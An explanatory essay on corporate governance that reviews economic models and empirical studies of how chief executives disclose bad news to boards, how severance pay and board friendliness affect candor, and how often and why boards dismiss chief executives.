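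The two theories disagree about what a chief executive expects to happen after giving the board a gloomy report. Inderst and Mueller assume the chief executive expects to be dismissed, and so is tempted to sound too cheerful. In Meng's model, a gloomy report can bring an easier target and a larger bonus, which tempts the chief executive to sound too gloomy, and the threat of dismissal helps to keep the chief executive honest. Both could happen in one company. For instance, a chief executive might be too pessimistic about next year's budget while hiding a failed product launch. Inderst and Mueller's theory seems to better fit a board deciding whether it has the wrong person, since the directors in Meng's model already know that a replacement would be no more able. Meng's theory is more useful for a board negotiating targets with someone it would otherwise keep.

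In start-ups and innovative industries, where choosing the right project matters more, Meng expects dismissals to depend less on performance. If that is correct, a company may have good reasons to tolerate bad results, and an outsider could easily assume, wrongly, that its board is uninformed.

### Does severance pay bring out bad news sooner?

Ideally, a researcher would compare what chief executives knew with what they told their directors, under different severance terms. The available studies look at what companies told investors, which is easier to observe.

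Ling compared companies by their chief executives' severance agreements. A single-trigger agreement pays after any dismissal without cause, or after a resignation for a good reason such as a change of duties. A double-trigger agreement pays only if the dismissal or resignation comes within a set period after the company changes hands. Companies whose chief executive had only a single-trigger agreement disclosed bad news earlier. The link was stronger where the chief executive's pay varied more with performance, as one would expect from Inderst and Mueller's combination of severance and incentive pay. It also held in chief executives' last year in office, when results were usually poorer and the news mattered more. Ling controlled for company size, past accounting practice, lenders' demands and the legal environment of the industry.

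Ling found no such link for chief executives who had both kinds of agreement, which fits the theory less well. They would also receive severance pay after an ordinary dismissal, so if protection against dismissal were enough to make chief executives disclose bad news early, they should have done so too. Perhaps the prospect of a takeover gave them a different reason to delay, but that would mean protection against dismissal does not always lead to early disclosure.

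The companies also chose whether to offer severance agreements, which Ling notes are more common where performance is unstable and governance is strong. A well-governed company might publish bad news promptly with or without such an agreement, so Ling warns that the role of severance pay "may not be causal".

The size of the package may matter as well. The University of Georgia's press release *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* describes research by Baginski, Campbell, Hinson and Koo on the earnings forecasts that US companies give investors. Earlier researchers had concluded that companies stopped delaying bad news after 2000, when a new rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, required them to tell all investors at the same time. The four thought this odd, since a chief executive can obey the rule by telling nobody. They found that companies had also changed the form of their forecasts, for instance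 by giving a range of earnings instead of a single figure. Once they allowed for this, the rule made little difference to the delay.

Severance pay did seem to make a difference, but only in the top half of packages, which the press release puts at about $8 million, or nine times a typical chief executive's yearly salary. Companies with packages that large released good and bad news equally promptly. Smaller packages had little visible effect, which fits Inderst and Mueller's model, where a small package should bring out only the worst news. But this evidence is also correlational, and companies that promise $8 million probably differ from others in size and in the kind of person they hire.

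Chief executives delay bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it and they will never have to release it, according to the researcher John Campbell. The models leave out this motive. In Inderst and Mueller's model, the chief executive receives one signal and makes one decision, whereas a real chief executive can keep waiting another month without ever deciding to deceive anyone.

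Neither study has data on what the directors knew. A chief executive might tell the board about a bad quarter weeks before telling the market, and the directors might agree to the delay. Another might publish a disappointing forecast on time but keep the reasons for it from the board, which would need them to judge whether it had the right person.

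## Can a friendlier board learn more?

Severance pay makes it easier for a chief executive to deliver bad news and leave, but boards also need candor from chief executives who intend to stay. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2003) suggests that directors can offer advice in return for that candor. Many directors run other companies and may well know whether a plan to enter a new market is sound. They can't advise on the plan until they hear about it, but hearing about it also makes them better able to interfere. A chief executive who wants the advice but fears the interference may be more open with a friendly board, which is reluctant to overrule the chief executive and therefore monitors less.

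The 2003 draft applies this argument to a board that monitors the chief executive in order to decide whether to dismiss them. In the version published in 2007, "monitoring" means taking a decision about a project away from the chief executive, who keeps the job either way. The published model doesn't deal directly with dismissal, but it makes the bargain easier to follow.

### Advice in return for candor

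The published model runs as follows:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be, *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more independent the board, the less it costs the directors to overrule the chief executive.
2. The chief executive picks a project and decides whether to tell the board about it.
3. The board chooses how intensely to monitor, which is the probability *π* that it will take over the decision.
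4. If the board takes over, it settles the details of the project itself. Otherwise it gives advice, and the chief executive decides.

In a short version of the model, the open question is how large the project should be. The best size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and directors who know what the project is can work it out from their own experience. The loss from choosing the wrong size is the square of the error. The chief executive wants the project to be larger than the best size by an amount *g*, and gets a private benefit *b* from being in control, which disappears if the board takes over.

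The disagreement over size limits how precise the advice can be. If the directors named the exact best size, the chief executive would add *g* to it. The directors would therefore be tempted to name a lower figure, and the chief executive would stop believing them. They can still give credible rough advice. With *g* = 0.05, they can convey at most which of three ranges contains the best size: below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87. The lowest range is the widest because directors are most tempted to understate the best size.

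Without advice, the chief executive's average squared error is *σ*²M = 1/12, or about 0.0833. The rough advice lowers it to *σ*²ε, about 0.0159, so the advice is worth about 0.0674 to the chief executive.

An informed board that takes over eliminates the remaining error, *σ*²ε. Suppose that the effort and unpleasantness of taking over with probability *π* reduce the directors' payoff by *π*²/(2*I*). Their best choice is then *π* = *I* × *σ*²ε. A board that knows nothing about the project has no better one to put in its place, so it leaves the decision to the chief executive. Telling the board about the project therefore exposes the chief executive to being overruled.

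A chief executive who keeps quiet gets *b* − *σ*²M. One who tells the board gets *b* − *σ*²ε, but only with probability 1 − *π*, and gets nothing if the board takes over. Telling the board is worthwhile if

*π*(*b* − *σ*²ε) ≤ *σ*²M − *σ*²ε

The left side is what the chief executive expects to lose by being overruled, and the right side is the value of the advice. Substituting the board's choice of *π* gives the highest level of independence at which the chief executive still shares:

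*I*′ = (*σ*²M − *σ*²ε) / [*σ*²ε(*b* − *σ*²ε)]

If *b* is below about 4.25, *I*′ is above 1, and even a fully independent board hears about the project. If *b* is 8, *I*′ is about 0.53. A fully independent board would then overrule an open chief executive only 1.6% of the time, but the chief executive would lose about 0.127 on average from this, nearly twice what the advice is worth. (This short version leaves out the direct cost of the disagreement over size, *g*² = 0.0025. Including it would lower *I*′ from 0.53 to about 0.46.)

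In this example, shareholders gain far more than they lose from a friendlier board. If the chief executive shared information either way, they would lose about 0.0001 when independence fell from 1 to 0.53, whereas they would lose nearly 0.07 if the chief executive stayed silent. But the example makes the case for a friendlier board look stronger, because the board hardly ever overrules anyone and so loses little by being less independent. Independence also causes silence in the example only if the chief executive values control at more than 60 times the worth of the advice.

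Friendliness also has no effect if the two sides disagree too much. Once *g* reaches 0.25, the directors can't give any advice that the chief executive would believe. The chief executive then gains nothing by sharing information, and any risk of being overruled is a reason to keep quiet.

### When the chief executive's job is at stake

In the draft, a chief executive who shares information risks losing the job. At first nobody, including the chief executive, knows whether the chief executive is good or bad. A good one always correctly assesses the company's circumstances, such as the size of a new market, and a bad one sometimes gets them wrong. The directors need to know the chief executive's assessment to give good advice. If they then monitor, they learn the actual circumstances, and a mistaken assessment shows that the chief executive is bad.

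The earlier company is worth 100 under a good chief executive and 40 under a bad one, and there is a 70% chance that the incumbent is good. In this model, a replacement is an average newcomer, under whom the company is worth an expected 82, and making the change costs nothing. Suppose a bad chief executive reads the circumstances correctly 60% of the time, and a board that monitors has a 20% chance of learning the chief executive's ability directly.

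If the chief executive has kept quiet, a board that monitors will dismiss in 6% of cases. If the chief executive has shared the reading, the directors can also catch some bad chief executives by their mistakes, and the figure rises to 15.6%. Sharing therefore adds 9.6 percentage points to the risk of dismissal, and this extra risk is *κ* in the draft's condition for sharing:

*wR* + *πwN* ≥ *πκb*

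Here *w* is the fraction of the company that the chief executive owns, *R* is the value of better advice, *N* is what the company gains when a monitoring board is better informed, and *b* is the value of keeping the job. Good advice is worth more to a chief executive with a large shareholding, but an informed board is a greater threat to one who values the job highly.

The draft finds three possible outcomes, depending on how much the chief executive cares about keeping the job. If the chief executive doesn't care much, the board can monitor as much as it likes and still be told everything. If the job matters more, the board does best to monitor at the highest level at which the chief executive will still share information. If the job matters enormously, the board would have to give up too much monitoring to get that information, so it monitors harder and is told nothing.

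Monitoring therefore follows a rough U shape as *b* rises. It falls while directors hold back to keep the chief executive sharing information, then jumps when they give up on getting that information. It doesn't return to its original level, because an uninformed board gains less from monitoring. The pattern is similar as the chief executive's shareholding grows.

The middle case matters most for the power to dismiss, because a passive board in that case may know a great deal. In the example, monitoring a silent chief executive adds 2.5 to the company's average value through better dismissals, and monitoring an open one adds about 6.6. A friendly board that monitored only 40% of the time would therefore gain slightly more from the power to dismiss than a strict board that always monitored but heard nothing. A friendly board that monitored only 20% of the time would gain about half as much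 as the strict board, and only better advice could make up the difference.

A strict board that promised this restraint might not be believed, because its directors would want to act on the chief executive's information once they had heard it. As in Laux's model, the solution is to appoint directors who really are reluctant to act, though this becomes a problem if the chief executive turns out to be much worse than anyone expected.

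### Why directors can't simply punish silence

Directors could threaten to dismiss any chief executive who withholds information from them. In many economic models, this threat is enough to make nearly everyone disclose what they know, because the listener assumes that anyone with good news would have shared it and so treats silence as bad news.

Adams and Ferreira avoid this result in two ways. The information in the draft concerns the company's circumstances and doesn't reveal the chief executive's ability by itself, so withholding it isn't a sign of incompetence. More importantly, they argue that directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they lack. A board can't dismiss someone for withholding a market study if no director knows that the study exists. For the same reason, it can't easily write a contract that pays for the study.

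This argument is most convincing for new and unusual decisions, the kind the draft discusses. It is weaker for information directors expect to see regularly, like the operational indicators that stopped reaching one of the Israeli boards. The model also assumes that anything the chief executive says is true, since the board can check it later, so it covers a chief executive who keeps quiet about a doubtful market but not one who invents customers.

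### Two boards instead of one

A company could avoid the trade-off by having different people advise and supervise the chief executive. If the advisers have no say over dismissal, the chief executive can safely discuss a doubtful plan with them. The supervising directors can then be as independent as shareholders like, because their strictness no longer discourages the chief executive from asking for advice. In the draft, rules that make boards more independent may hurt shareholders under a one-tier system but not under a two-tier one.

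The draft still ranks a one-tier board first if it can monitor fully and hear everything, since it can use the same information for advice and for dismissal. Separating advisers from supervisors becomes attractive when a single board would have to be very friendly to hear anything. But the supervisors then don't hear what the chief executive tells the advisers and have to get their facts from someone else, which was a problem at the German payments company Wirecard. The arrangement also depends on advisers keeping secrets, because if they talk to the supervisors, what the chief executive tells them can again be used for dismissal.

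*When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?* (Isaka, 2016) also extends the 2007 model, by comparing two kinds of board. An "informed" board has knowledge from both inside and outside the company, while an "uninformed" board has only inside knowledge. Shareholders generally prefer the informed board. But if it can easily overrule the chief executive, even a badly informed chief executive will avoid consulting it. The same chief executive would consult an uninformed board, whose inside knowledge can fill in the missing facts and which has less reason to take over. Shareholders may therefore prefer an uninformed board if badly informed chief executives are common and inside knowledge is valuable.

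Isaka offers this as one possible reason why 247 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange still had no outside directors in May 2016. Companies with more foreign shareholders tended to have more outsiders, which fits the model if foreign owners mind boardroom conflict less. But foreign owners may ask for outsiders because they are used to boards that have them.

### When a hostile board learns more

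In Adams and Ferreira's model, directors can learn little unless the chief executive shares information. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) lets directors investigate as well. The board decides how much to invest, and the chief executive always wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. Shareholders can choose a friendly board, which somewhat shares the chief executive's preference for investing too much, a hostile board, which wants to invest too little, or a board that wants what they want.

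Suppose the right investment is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the chief executive has a forecast that is correct 70% of the time. Shareholders want to invest 0.7 after a forecast of 1 and 0.3 after a forecast of 0. The chief executive wants to invest 0.25 more in each case.

When the forecast is bad, the chief executive wants to invest 0.55. An unbiased board that trusted the report would invest 0.7 after a good forecast and 0.3 after a bad one. Because 0.55 is closer to 0.7, the chief executive tells the board that the forecast is good. The directors expect this, so they ignore the report and invest 0.5. A friendly board that wants to invest 0.05 more than the shareholders do would choose 0.75 or 0.35. Since 0.55 is halfway between them, the chief executive has no reason to lie. Shareholders lose 0.00125 because the board invests slightly too much, but they gain 0.02 because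 it now knows the forecast.

An unbiased board could get the same result by committing to invest 0.75 after a good report and 0.35 after a bad one. The commitment would have to be binding, because after a bad report the board would rather invest 0.3. If directors can't investigate, a friendly board is therefore a substitute for a binding commitment by an unbiased one.

The answer changes when directors can work to find out the right investment themselves. The more they dislike the decision they would otherwise have to make, the harder they look. A board committed to investments of 0.75 and 0.35 has to offer those amounts whatever its own preferences, because the amounts depend on what the chief executive wants. A hostile board dislikes those amounts more than an unbiased board does, so it investigates more. In this example, the best board for shareholders would want to invest 0.15 less than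 shareholders do. If it were any more hostile, it would stop listening to the chief executive.

Hostility can also be best for a board that can't commit itself, if the chief executive doesn't know much. A forecast that is right only 55% of the time, for example, tells the board little. For some levels of disagreement, shareholders then do best with directors so hostile that the chief executive's reports become useless, because those directors will investigate for themselves. Baldenius and colleagues find that shareholders can be better off when such a board can't commit itself, since a commitment would get it some information from the chief executive but make it investigate less.

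The case for a friendlier board still holds when the chief executive knows a lot, the directors can't commit in advance to how they will act, and the two sides disagree moderately. This describes many boards that depend on management for information. But in this model, a hostile board can uncover the truth through its own effort, without the chief executive's help. If directors can investigate only by asking management for another report, hostility may make the chief executive less candid without giving them another way to learn the facts.

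### What Swedish directors said

It is hard to observe whether chief executives tell friendly boards more, so Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, asked the directors. In 2006 she sent a survey to all resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies, and 502 directors and 126 chief executives or their deputies replied. The directors rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed with a series of statements, some about a recent strategic decision.

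On average, the directors agreed fairly strongly that management gave them enough information (4.8). They were lukewarm about whether the chief executive often asked for their advice (4.0), and mostly disagreed that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy (2.5).

Directors who said the chief executive often asked for their advice also felt better informed. Each extra point of agreement that the chief executive did so went with about 24% higher odds of a higher information score, after controlling for factors such as company size and the director's experience. Directors who called themselves friends of the chief executive were more likely to say they gave advice, and each extra point of friendship went with about 52% higher odds.

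These results fit the theory, but they link friendship to information only indirectly. Adams shows that friends give more advice and that advisers feel better informed, but doesn't include friendship in the regressions for information. Cause and effect could also be reversed in either step. A chief executive may ask for advice from directors who already know the business, and years of giving advice may lead to friendship.

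Two other results fit the model less well. Directors who spent more of their time evaluating management didn't feel significantly less informed, although they spoke up less and thought the chief executive valued their views less. Friends of the chief executive were also no less likely than other directors to see themselves mainly as monitors. Either friendship doesn't reduce monitoring, and so isn't the kind of friendliness in the model, or directors go easy on a friend without noticing.

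The bigger problem is that a director who has never heard of the missing market study will report having enough information. Adams and Ferreira rule out punishment because directors don't know what they are missing. If that is right, directors can't report it in a survey either. The two sides also gave very different answers about who made the final strategic decisions. Directors gave the board 4.9 and management 2.9, while the chief executives and deputies gave management 3.9 and the board 3.5. Swedish boards may also differ from American ones, because large shareholders often sit on them and no more than one senior manager can.

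### Evidence from takeovers and share prices

Breno Schmidt used public data to study takeovers, in which directors may know things about the target's industry that the chief executive doesn't. According to Adams's summary of his 2008 draft, which became a journal article in 2015, buyers whose chief executives had social ties to the board earned higher returns when they needed more advice, for instance because the target was in a different industry. This is a better test than comparing friendly and unfriendly boards, because the theory predicts that friendliness helps most where advice is valuable. But Schmidt could not see what the chief executives told anyone. Well-connected directors may give better advice because they know the chief executive's weaknesses or know useful people, even if they hear no more than other directors.

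Adams also describes a study by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, which found that where information about a company was hard to get, its performance got worse when it added outside directors. This would happen if the chief executive stopped sharing information with the board, but also if the outside directors couldn't understand what they were told.

However, Isaka cites research in which independent directors did well enough when trading their own companies' shares to suggest that they had inside information. Two studies from 2013 also linked independent boards to better operating performance. These findings don't contradict the model outright, because it predicts that chief executives will withhold information only when board independence exceeds the threshold. But the findings do make it less likely that independence usually leaves directors uninformed.

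Adams and Ferreira's test used 358 large American companies in 1998. They measured monitoring by the share of outside directors and by the time directors gave to monitoring committees, and reported some evidence for the U shape. But they acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much information managers share with their boards. A U shape could have other causes, and a board may be friendly for reasons other than a bargain over information. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, successful chief executives are hard to replace, so they get friendlier boards. Directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure may also be friendly because they feel grateful.

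A convincing test would compare what chief executives knew with what they told their directors. A researcher would need internal reports and board papers from companies that had to add independent directors and from similar companies that already had enough. The stock exchange rules that followed the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s divided companies in this way. If the model is right, chief executives who value their jobs highly should have started leaving information out of their board papers, especially about new ventures, when the stricter directors arrived. Chief executives with little to lose should have reported as much as before. If even those who valued their jobs highly kept reporting as much as before, the model would be wrong about why friendly boards are useful, even if companies with friendly boards made better takeovers.

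## How often are chief executives fired for poor performance?

Outsiders rarely learn what a chief executive told the board, but they can see who left, when, and how the company was doing at the time. Estimates for large US companies usually put dismissals at 2% to 3% of chief executives a year. Lyman's data on North American listed companies from 1994 to 2019 show 5,005 departures in 42,513 company-years, or about 12% a year. Of those departures, 1,260 count as forced, or 3% a year.

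Chief executives are more likely to be dismissed at some point in their tenure than a yearly rate suggests. Those in Lyman's sample stay in the job for 8.3 years on average, and about 26% of completed tenures end in dismissal. Whether that is too few depends on how many chief executives deserved to be dismissed and on whether researchers can tell which departures were dismissals.

### Telling a dismissal from a resignation

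Companies don't have to reveal why a chief executive left. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, point out that the board and the departing executive usually both want it to look voluntary. Most researchers therefore rely on a set of rules that Robert Parrino published in 1997, which work roughly as follows:

1. If the press reports that the board fired the chief executive, or that they left under pressure or over a disagreement about policy, the departure is forced.
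2. If there is no such report and the chief executive is 60 or older, the departure is voluntary.
3. If the chief executive is under 60, the departure is forced unless the press gives death, ill health or another job as the reason, or the company announced a retirement at least six months ahead.
4. The researcher can still change a forced departure under the third rule to a voluntary one if the press convincingly explains it by personal or business reasons that have nothing to do with the company.

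These rules can count a voluntary departure as a firing, for example when a 58-year-old chief executive retires at short notice to care for a parent without telling the press why. They can also record a firing as a retirement if the directors privately asked a 61-year-old to resign.

Gentry, Harrison, Quigley and Boivie sorted departures by reason in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (2021). They separated dismissals for bad results from dismissals for misconduct and other personal issues, which Parrino's rules combine, so researchers can study poor performance in particular. But the people who assign the reasons still depend on what companies and newspapers disclose.

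It can be hard to tell whether a chief executive was fired. On 12 November 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and director, effective immediately. Nvidia praised his contributions and gave no reason for his exit. Outlook India's *What Happened Behind Nvidia's Closed Doors Before Jensen Huang Resigned?* relayed a Reuters report that the directors had met the night before to decide whether to remove him, following press reports about his private life. Nvidia did not disclose whether they voted.

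Huang was 63, so under Parrino's rules the classification of his departure depends entirely on press reports. A researcher who trusted Reuters' unnamed source might call it forced, while one who relied on the company's release would call it voluntary. Neither would have grounds to attribute it to poor results.

NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang eleven days later. Six days before the reinstatement, the chair had told investors that the directors did not intend to take him back, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). NVIDIA said that discussions with Huang had satisfied the board of his candor, and that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident his return posed no national security risk. The directors reached this view before the independent investigation they had ordered was complete. A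 database that only compares the chief executive's name from one year to the next would probably show no departure.

### Departures that better results would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen estimate how many departures would not have happened if performance had been good, which avoids having to label each one forced or voluntary. They call these departures performance-induced turnover. The term covers chief executives who resign after three bad years as well as those the board removes for the same reason. It excludes chief executives of thriving companies who are fired over a personal scandal.

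The study's main sample covers US companies from 1993 to 2011, with 2,727 departures in 23,399 company-years. It is divided into tenths by performance, meaning the company's share returns relative to its industry, adjusted for volatility. With performance measured over three years, about 7.7% of chief executives in the best tenth leave each year, compared with 18.7% in the worst tenth.

The first of their two methods assumes that departures in the best tenth have nothing to do with performance and would have happened at the same rate anywhere. The extra departures in the worst tenth are then due to bad results. A few chief executives would have left in the same year for both reasons, so the calculation has to allow for the overlap:

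performance-induced rate = (total rate − other rate) / (1 − other rate)

The rate of performance-induced departures is (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year, for the worst-performing tenth, and averages 4.4% across the whole sample. Since 11.7% of chief executives leave each year for any reason, 38% of departures are performance-induced.

That estimate is probably low, because some chief executives who left with results in the best tenth might have kept the job if their results had been even better. The second method therefore models two kinds of departure, one unrelated to performance and one whose rate falls smoothly towards zero as performance improves. By this method, an estimated 2.1% of chief executives at the 95th percentile of performance leave because of performance each year, compared with 13.3% at the 5th percentile. The average across all chief executives is 6.4%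 a year, and these departures make up 55% of the total.

Jenter and Lewellen tested both methods on simulated data where they knew the right answer. The second method's estimate was close, and the first's was slightly too low. This shows that the methods work if their assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether real departures follow two independent processes. Much of the difference between 38% and 55% comes from the methods' different assumptions about successful companies, where there are few departures to learn from.

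Both estimates are well above the 13% to 21% of departures that earlier studies typically classed as forced. The difference comes mostly from departures labelled "voluntary". Their rate rises from 6.8% a year among the best-performing 5% of companies to 13.7% among the worst-performing 5%. Poor share-price performance should not double the rate of ordinary retirements. Under Parrino's rules, almost no departures of chief executives aged 60 or older count as dismissals, although departures in this group also become much more common when results are poor.

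The age rule changes the picture of long-serving chief executives too:

| Time in the job | Forced departures per year | Performance-induced departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Years 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Year 17 or later | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Jenter and Lewellen conclude that much of the decline in recorded forced turnover over a chief executive's tenure comes from how departures are classified. Chief executives with 17 years in the job are often over 60, and Parrino's rules assume that those who leave at that age retired. The decline is therefore weaker support than it seems for Hermalin and Weisbach's prediction that a chief executive becomes safer with time. Jenter and Lewellen also report a high rate of performance-induced turnover among founders, whom people usually think of as hard to remove.

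That does not quite show that boards stay strict, because the measure captures whether chief executives tend to leave when the company does badly, not who made the decision. A 66-year-old with poor results may retire a year early without any pressure from the directors, and the departure would still count as performance-induced. So would the departure of a chief executive whose illness hurt the company and then ended their career.

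The estimates may also be too low. Boards see things that share returns don't reflect, including soft information about the chief executive. Share prices also anticipate dismissals. In the earlier example, the company was worth 82 under a chief executive of unknown quality, 40 under a bad one and 72 under a replacement. Once investors discover that the chief executive is bad, the price falls only to 72 if they expect the board to act, but to 40 if they expect it to do nothing. So the more reliably a board dismisses bad chief executives, the milder the poor performance that appears to have triggered the dismissal.

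### What boards react to

A fair-minded board would presumably not blame a chief executive for a recession. If a company's shares fall by 30% while its industry's fall by 25%, the chief executive is responsible for a shortfall of about five percentage points, the same as if the shares had fallen by 5% in a flat industry. Simple theory predicts that a board would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

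In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Jenter and Kanaan studied how industry and market performance affected chief executive departures from 1993 to 2009, 875 of which were forced. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced departure. A weak overall stock market also made dismissal more likely, but by less.

Any director can look up industry results without asking management, so it is hard to explain this finding by saying that directors didn't know the industry was in trouble. They may have blamed the chief executive for bad luck, or given in to shareholders who wanted someone to blame. But dismissing more chief executives in a downturn could also be reasonable. Almost any strategy works in a boom, and a company that needs to cut costs may need a different leader from one that needs to expand. A downturn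 can also expose problems that management had kept from the board, because customers cancel orders and the cash runs out.

Boards also seem to have short memories. In the standard model of learning, a chief executive's ability never changes, and each year's results add one more noisy piece of evidence about it. Suppose ability varies between chief executives with a variance of 1, and the luck in each year's results also has a variance of 1. After *n* years, the board's best estimate is

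estimated ability = (sum of the *n* yearly results) / (*n* + 1)

The board weighs all past years equally, so after ten years, a bad first year does as much harm as a bad tenth year. But each new result gets less weight when it arrives, because the board already has more evidence. The first year's result initially gets a weight of 1/2, and the tenth year's gets 1/11.

Contrary to both predictions, Jenter and Lewellen find that performance-induced turnover depends on results from the last three to four years and hardly at all on earlier ones, and that it stays about as sensitive to new results for at least the first ten years of a chief executive's tenure. If ability were fixed, this steady sensitivity would mean that boards still knew little about it after a decade.

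Within this family of models, Jenter and Lewellen prefer the explanation that a chief executive's ability changes, or at least that the match between the executive and the company does. If ability in the example also shifts at random each year, with a variance of 0.5, the newest result always gets a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The last four years get 94% of the weight, which is close to how boards appear to weight results. The shifts have to be large for this explanation to work, and Jenter and Lewellen accept that a different kind of model might fit as well.

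If they are right, a board that got to know its chief executive well in the first five years may know rather little by the twelfth. Directors therefore can't safely rely on an old opinion and would need fresh information throughout the chief executive's tenure. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, by contrast, the board monitors less as the years pass.

Lyman also finds that boards learn slowly. His estimates imply that about 40% of the initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality remains after 15 years. If we measure uncertainty by variance and assume that ability is fixed, the simple formula above implies that the luck in each year's results has about ten times the variance of ability. With such poor evidence, boards will reward many chief executives for luck. In Lyman's model, roughly one in four chief executives at the 90th percentile for pay is worse than the average replacement.

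### Do boards fire too rarely?

Slow learning alone might explain the low dismissal rate, since a board with noisy evidence has good reason to wait. To show that boards dismiss too few chief executives, a researcher has to work out how many a board with the same evidence would dismiss if it cared only about shareholders.

Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) uses a model in which the board gradually learns about the chief executive's ability from evidence such as profits. The board dismisses the chief executive when the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost of making the change. That cost is unknown, but the model's dismissal rate matches the real one only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

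Part of such a cost may fall on the company, which has to find a successor, may owe severance pay and can lose momentum during the change. The directors themselves would bear the rest, since they may have to fire a friend or admit that they hired the wrong person. Taylor calls this second part entrenchment and finds that it accounts for most of the total.

In the same example, replacing the chief executive costs 10 and leaves the company worth 72. If the incumbent has a probability *p* of being good, the company is worth 40 + 60*p* with no change. Shareholders want a replacement whenever this is below 72, which means *p* is below 53%. If the directors dislike firing someone as much as losing another 20 in value, they will replace the incumbent only when 40 + 60*p* is below 52, which means *p* is below 20%. A chief executive whose *p* is between 20% and 53% therefore keeps the job even though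 shareholders want a replacement.

An outsider who saw only the dismissals would conclude that the board acted as if replacing the chief executive cost 30. To separate the real cost of 10 from the 20 that reflects the directors' personal discomfort, the outsider would need to look at the company's profits around the time of the change, which only the real cost should reduce.

In Taylor's model, removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed. Once a company has a weak chief executive, shareholders would be better off with a board willing to act. But Taylor notes that they may have needed a friendly board to attract a talented person in the first place, and the model leaves out that earlier choice. Adams and Ferreira's argument about candor gives another reason the gain might not appear in practice, since a chief executive might tell a stricter board less.

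Taylor fits his model to forced departures, so the dismissal rate he is trying to explain may be too low. Jenter and Lewellen's estimates are about twice as high. Some of the extra departures they count must be voluntary, but others are surely dismissals that the usual classification rules miss.

The earlier bell-curve example, in which the board sees a signal whose typical error is as large as the typical difference in ability, gives a rough idea of how much undercounting dismissals matters. In that example, a dismissal rate of 3% implies that the board acts as if replacing the chief executive loses the company 1.33 standard deviations of ability, and a rate of 6% implies a loss of 1.10. Doubling the dismissal rate therefore reduces the implied loss by only about 17%. Taylor's model is much richer, but the comparison suggests that undercounting alone would not fully account for the apparent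 entrenchment.

Lyman uses newer data and a model that also includes the chief executive's pay, and he too finds the dismissal rate well below the efficient level. He estimates that at a company of median size, a very good chief executive (at the 95th percentile) generates $155 million more cash flow a year than a very poor one (at the 5th). That is about 7% of the assets of the median company in the sample, which has $2.2 billion.

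### Does it matter who sits on the board?

If directors' reluctance is the main obstacle, replacing some of them with outsiders ought to help. In *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988), Michael Weisbach reported that poor results were more closely linked to a chief executive's resignation at companies where outsiders dominated the board. But companies that chose outside directors may have differed in other ways that made them quicker to dismiss a chief executive.

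*Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) better separates cause from effect by using a change in stock exchange rules. In 2003, new rules at the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and stricter independence in choosing new ones. Forced departures became more sensitive to performance at companies that had to change to comply than at those that already complied, meaning that the probability of a dismissal rose more steeply as results got worse. A fully independent nominating committee increased this sensitivity even where most of the board was already independent.

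Lyman's estimates seem to contradict this. He finds that directors on boards with low independence see replacing a chief executive as about 15% more costly than directors on boards with high independence do, a difference he considers small.

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because independence can change dismissals while hardly changing entrenchment. Few chief executives are close to the point of dismissal, so a small change in that point can have a proportionally large effect on the number dismissed. In the bell-curve example with a 3% dismissal rate, raising the cost of dismissal by 15% would cut the rate to about 1.5%. A researcher who counted dismissals would see a large effect of independence, while one who estimated the cost would see a modest one. This is only an illustration, and Lyman's own model might give a smaller change in dismissals.

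Formal independence may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, found that dismissal was less sensitive to performance when a larger share of the board had joined after the chief executive took office, even when those directors were independent under the usual definition. Lyman cites the paper as consistent with his own result. Its finding would explain why adding independent directors might achieve little if the chief executive helps to pick them. It also fits Guo and Masulis's finding on nominating committees and the bargaining over board seats in Hermalin and Weisbach's model.

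None of these studies shows that the more independent boards knew more. If Adams and Ferreira are right, a chief executive tells a strict board less, so its directors have to rely on public results. That alone would make dismissals follow the share price more closely. Guo and Masulis interpret the higher sensitivity of dismissals to performance as better monitoring, and they may well be right, but it could also result from boards having lost private information.

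### One dismissal rate, several explanations

Earlier studies found that companies in the worst tenth for performance were only two to six percentage points more likely to force out their chief executive in a given year than companies in the best tenth. A board may keep a poorly performing chief executive because a change would be expensive, or because it doesn't know how badly the chief executive is doing. It may also be too loyal, which is how people often interpret such figures.

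Researchers cannot tell from dismissals alone whether boards keep chief executives because replacing them is costly or because directors are loyal to them. In the example where replacing the chief executive cost 10 and the directors' discomfort counted for 20, a board with no discomfort and a real cost of 30 would have made the same decisions, but only that board would have been right to make them.

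Missing information can produce the same pattern. The table below uses the bell-curve example again and assumes that every board dismisses 3% of chief executives. For different amounts of error in the board's signal, it shows the cost that would explain this rate and how often the board would dismiss a very weak chief executive, one whose ability is two standard deviations below average.

| Typical error in the signal | Cost that explains a 3% dismissal rate | Very weak chief executives dismissed |
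|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 42% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 9% |

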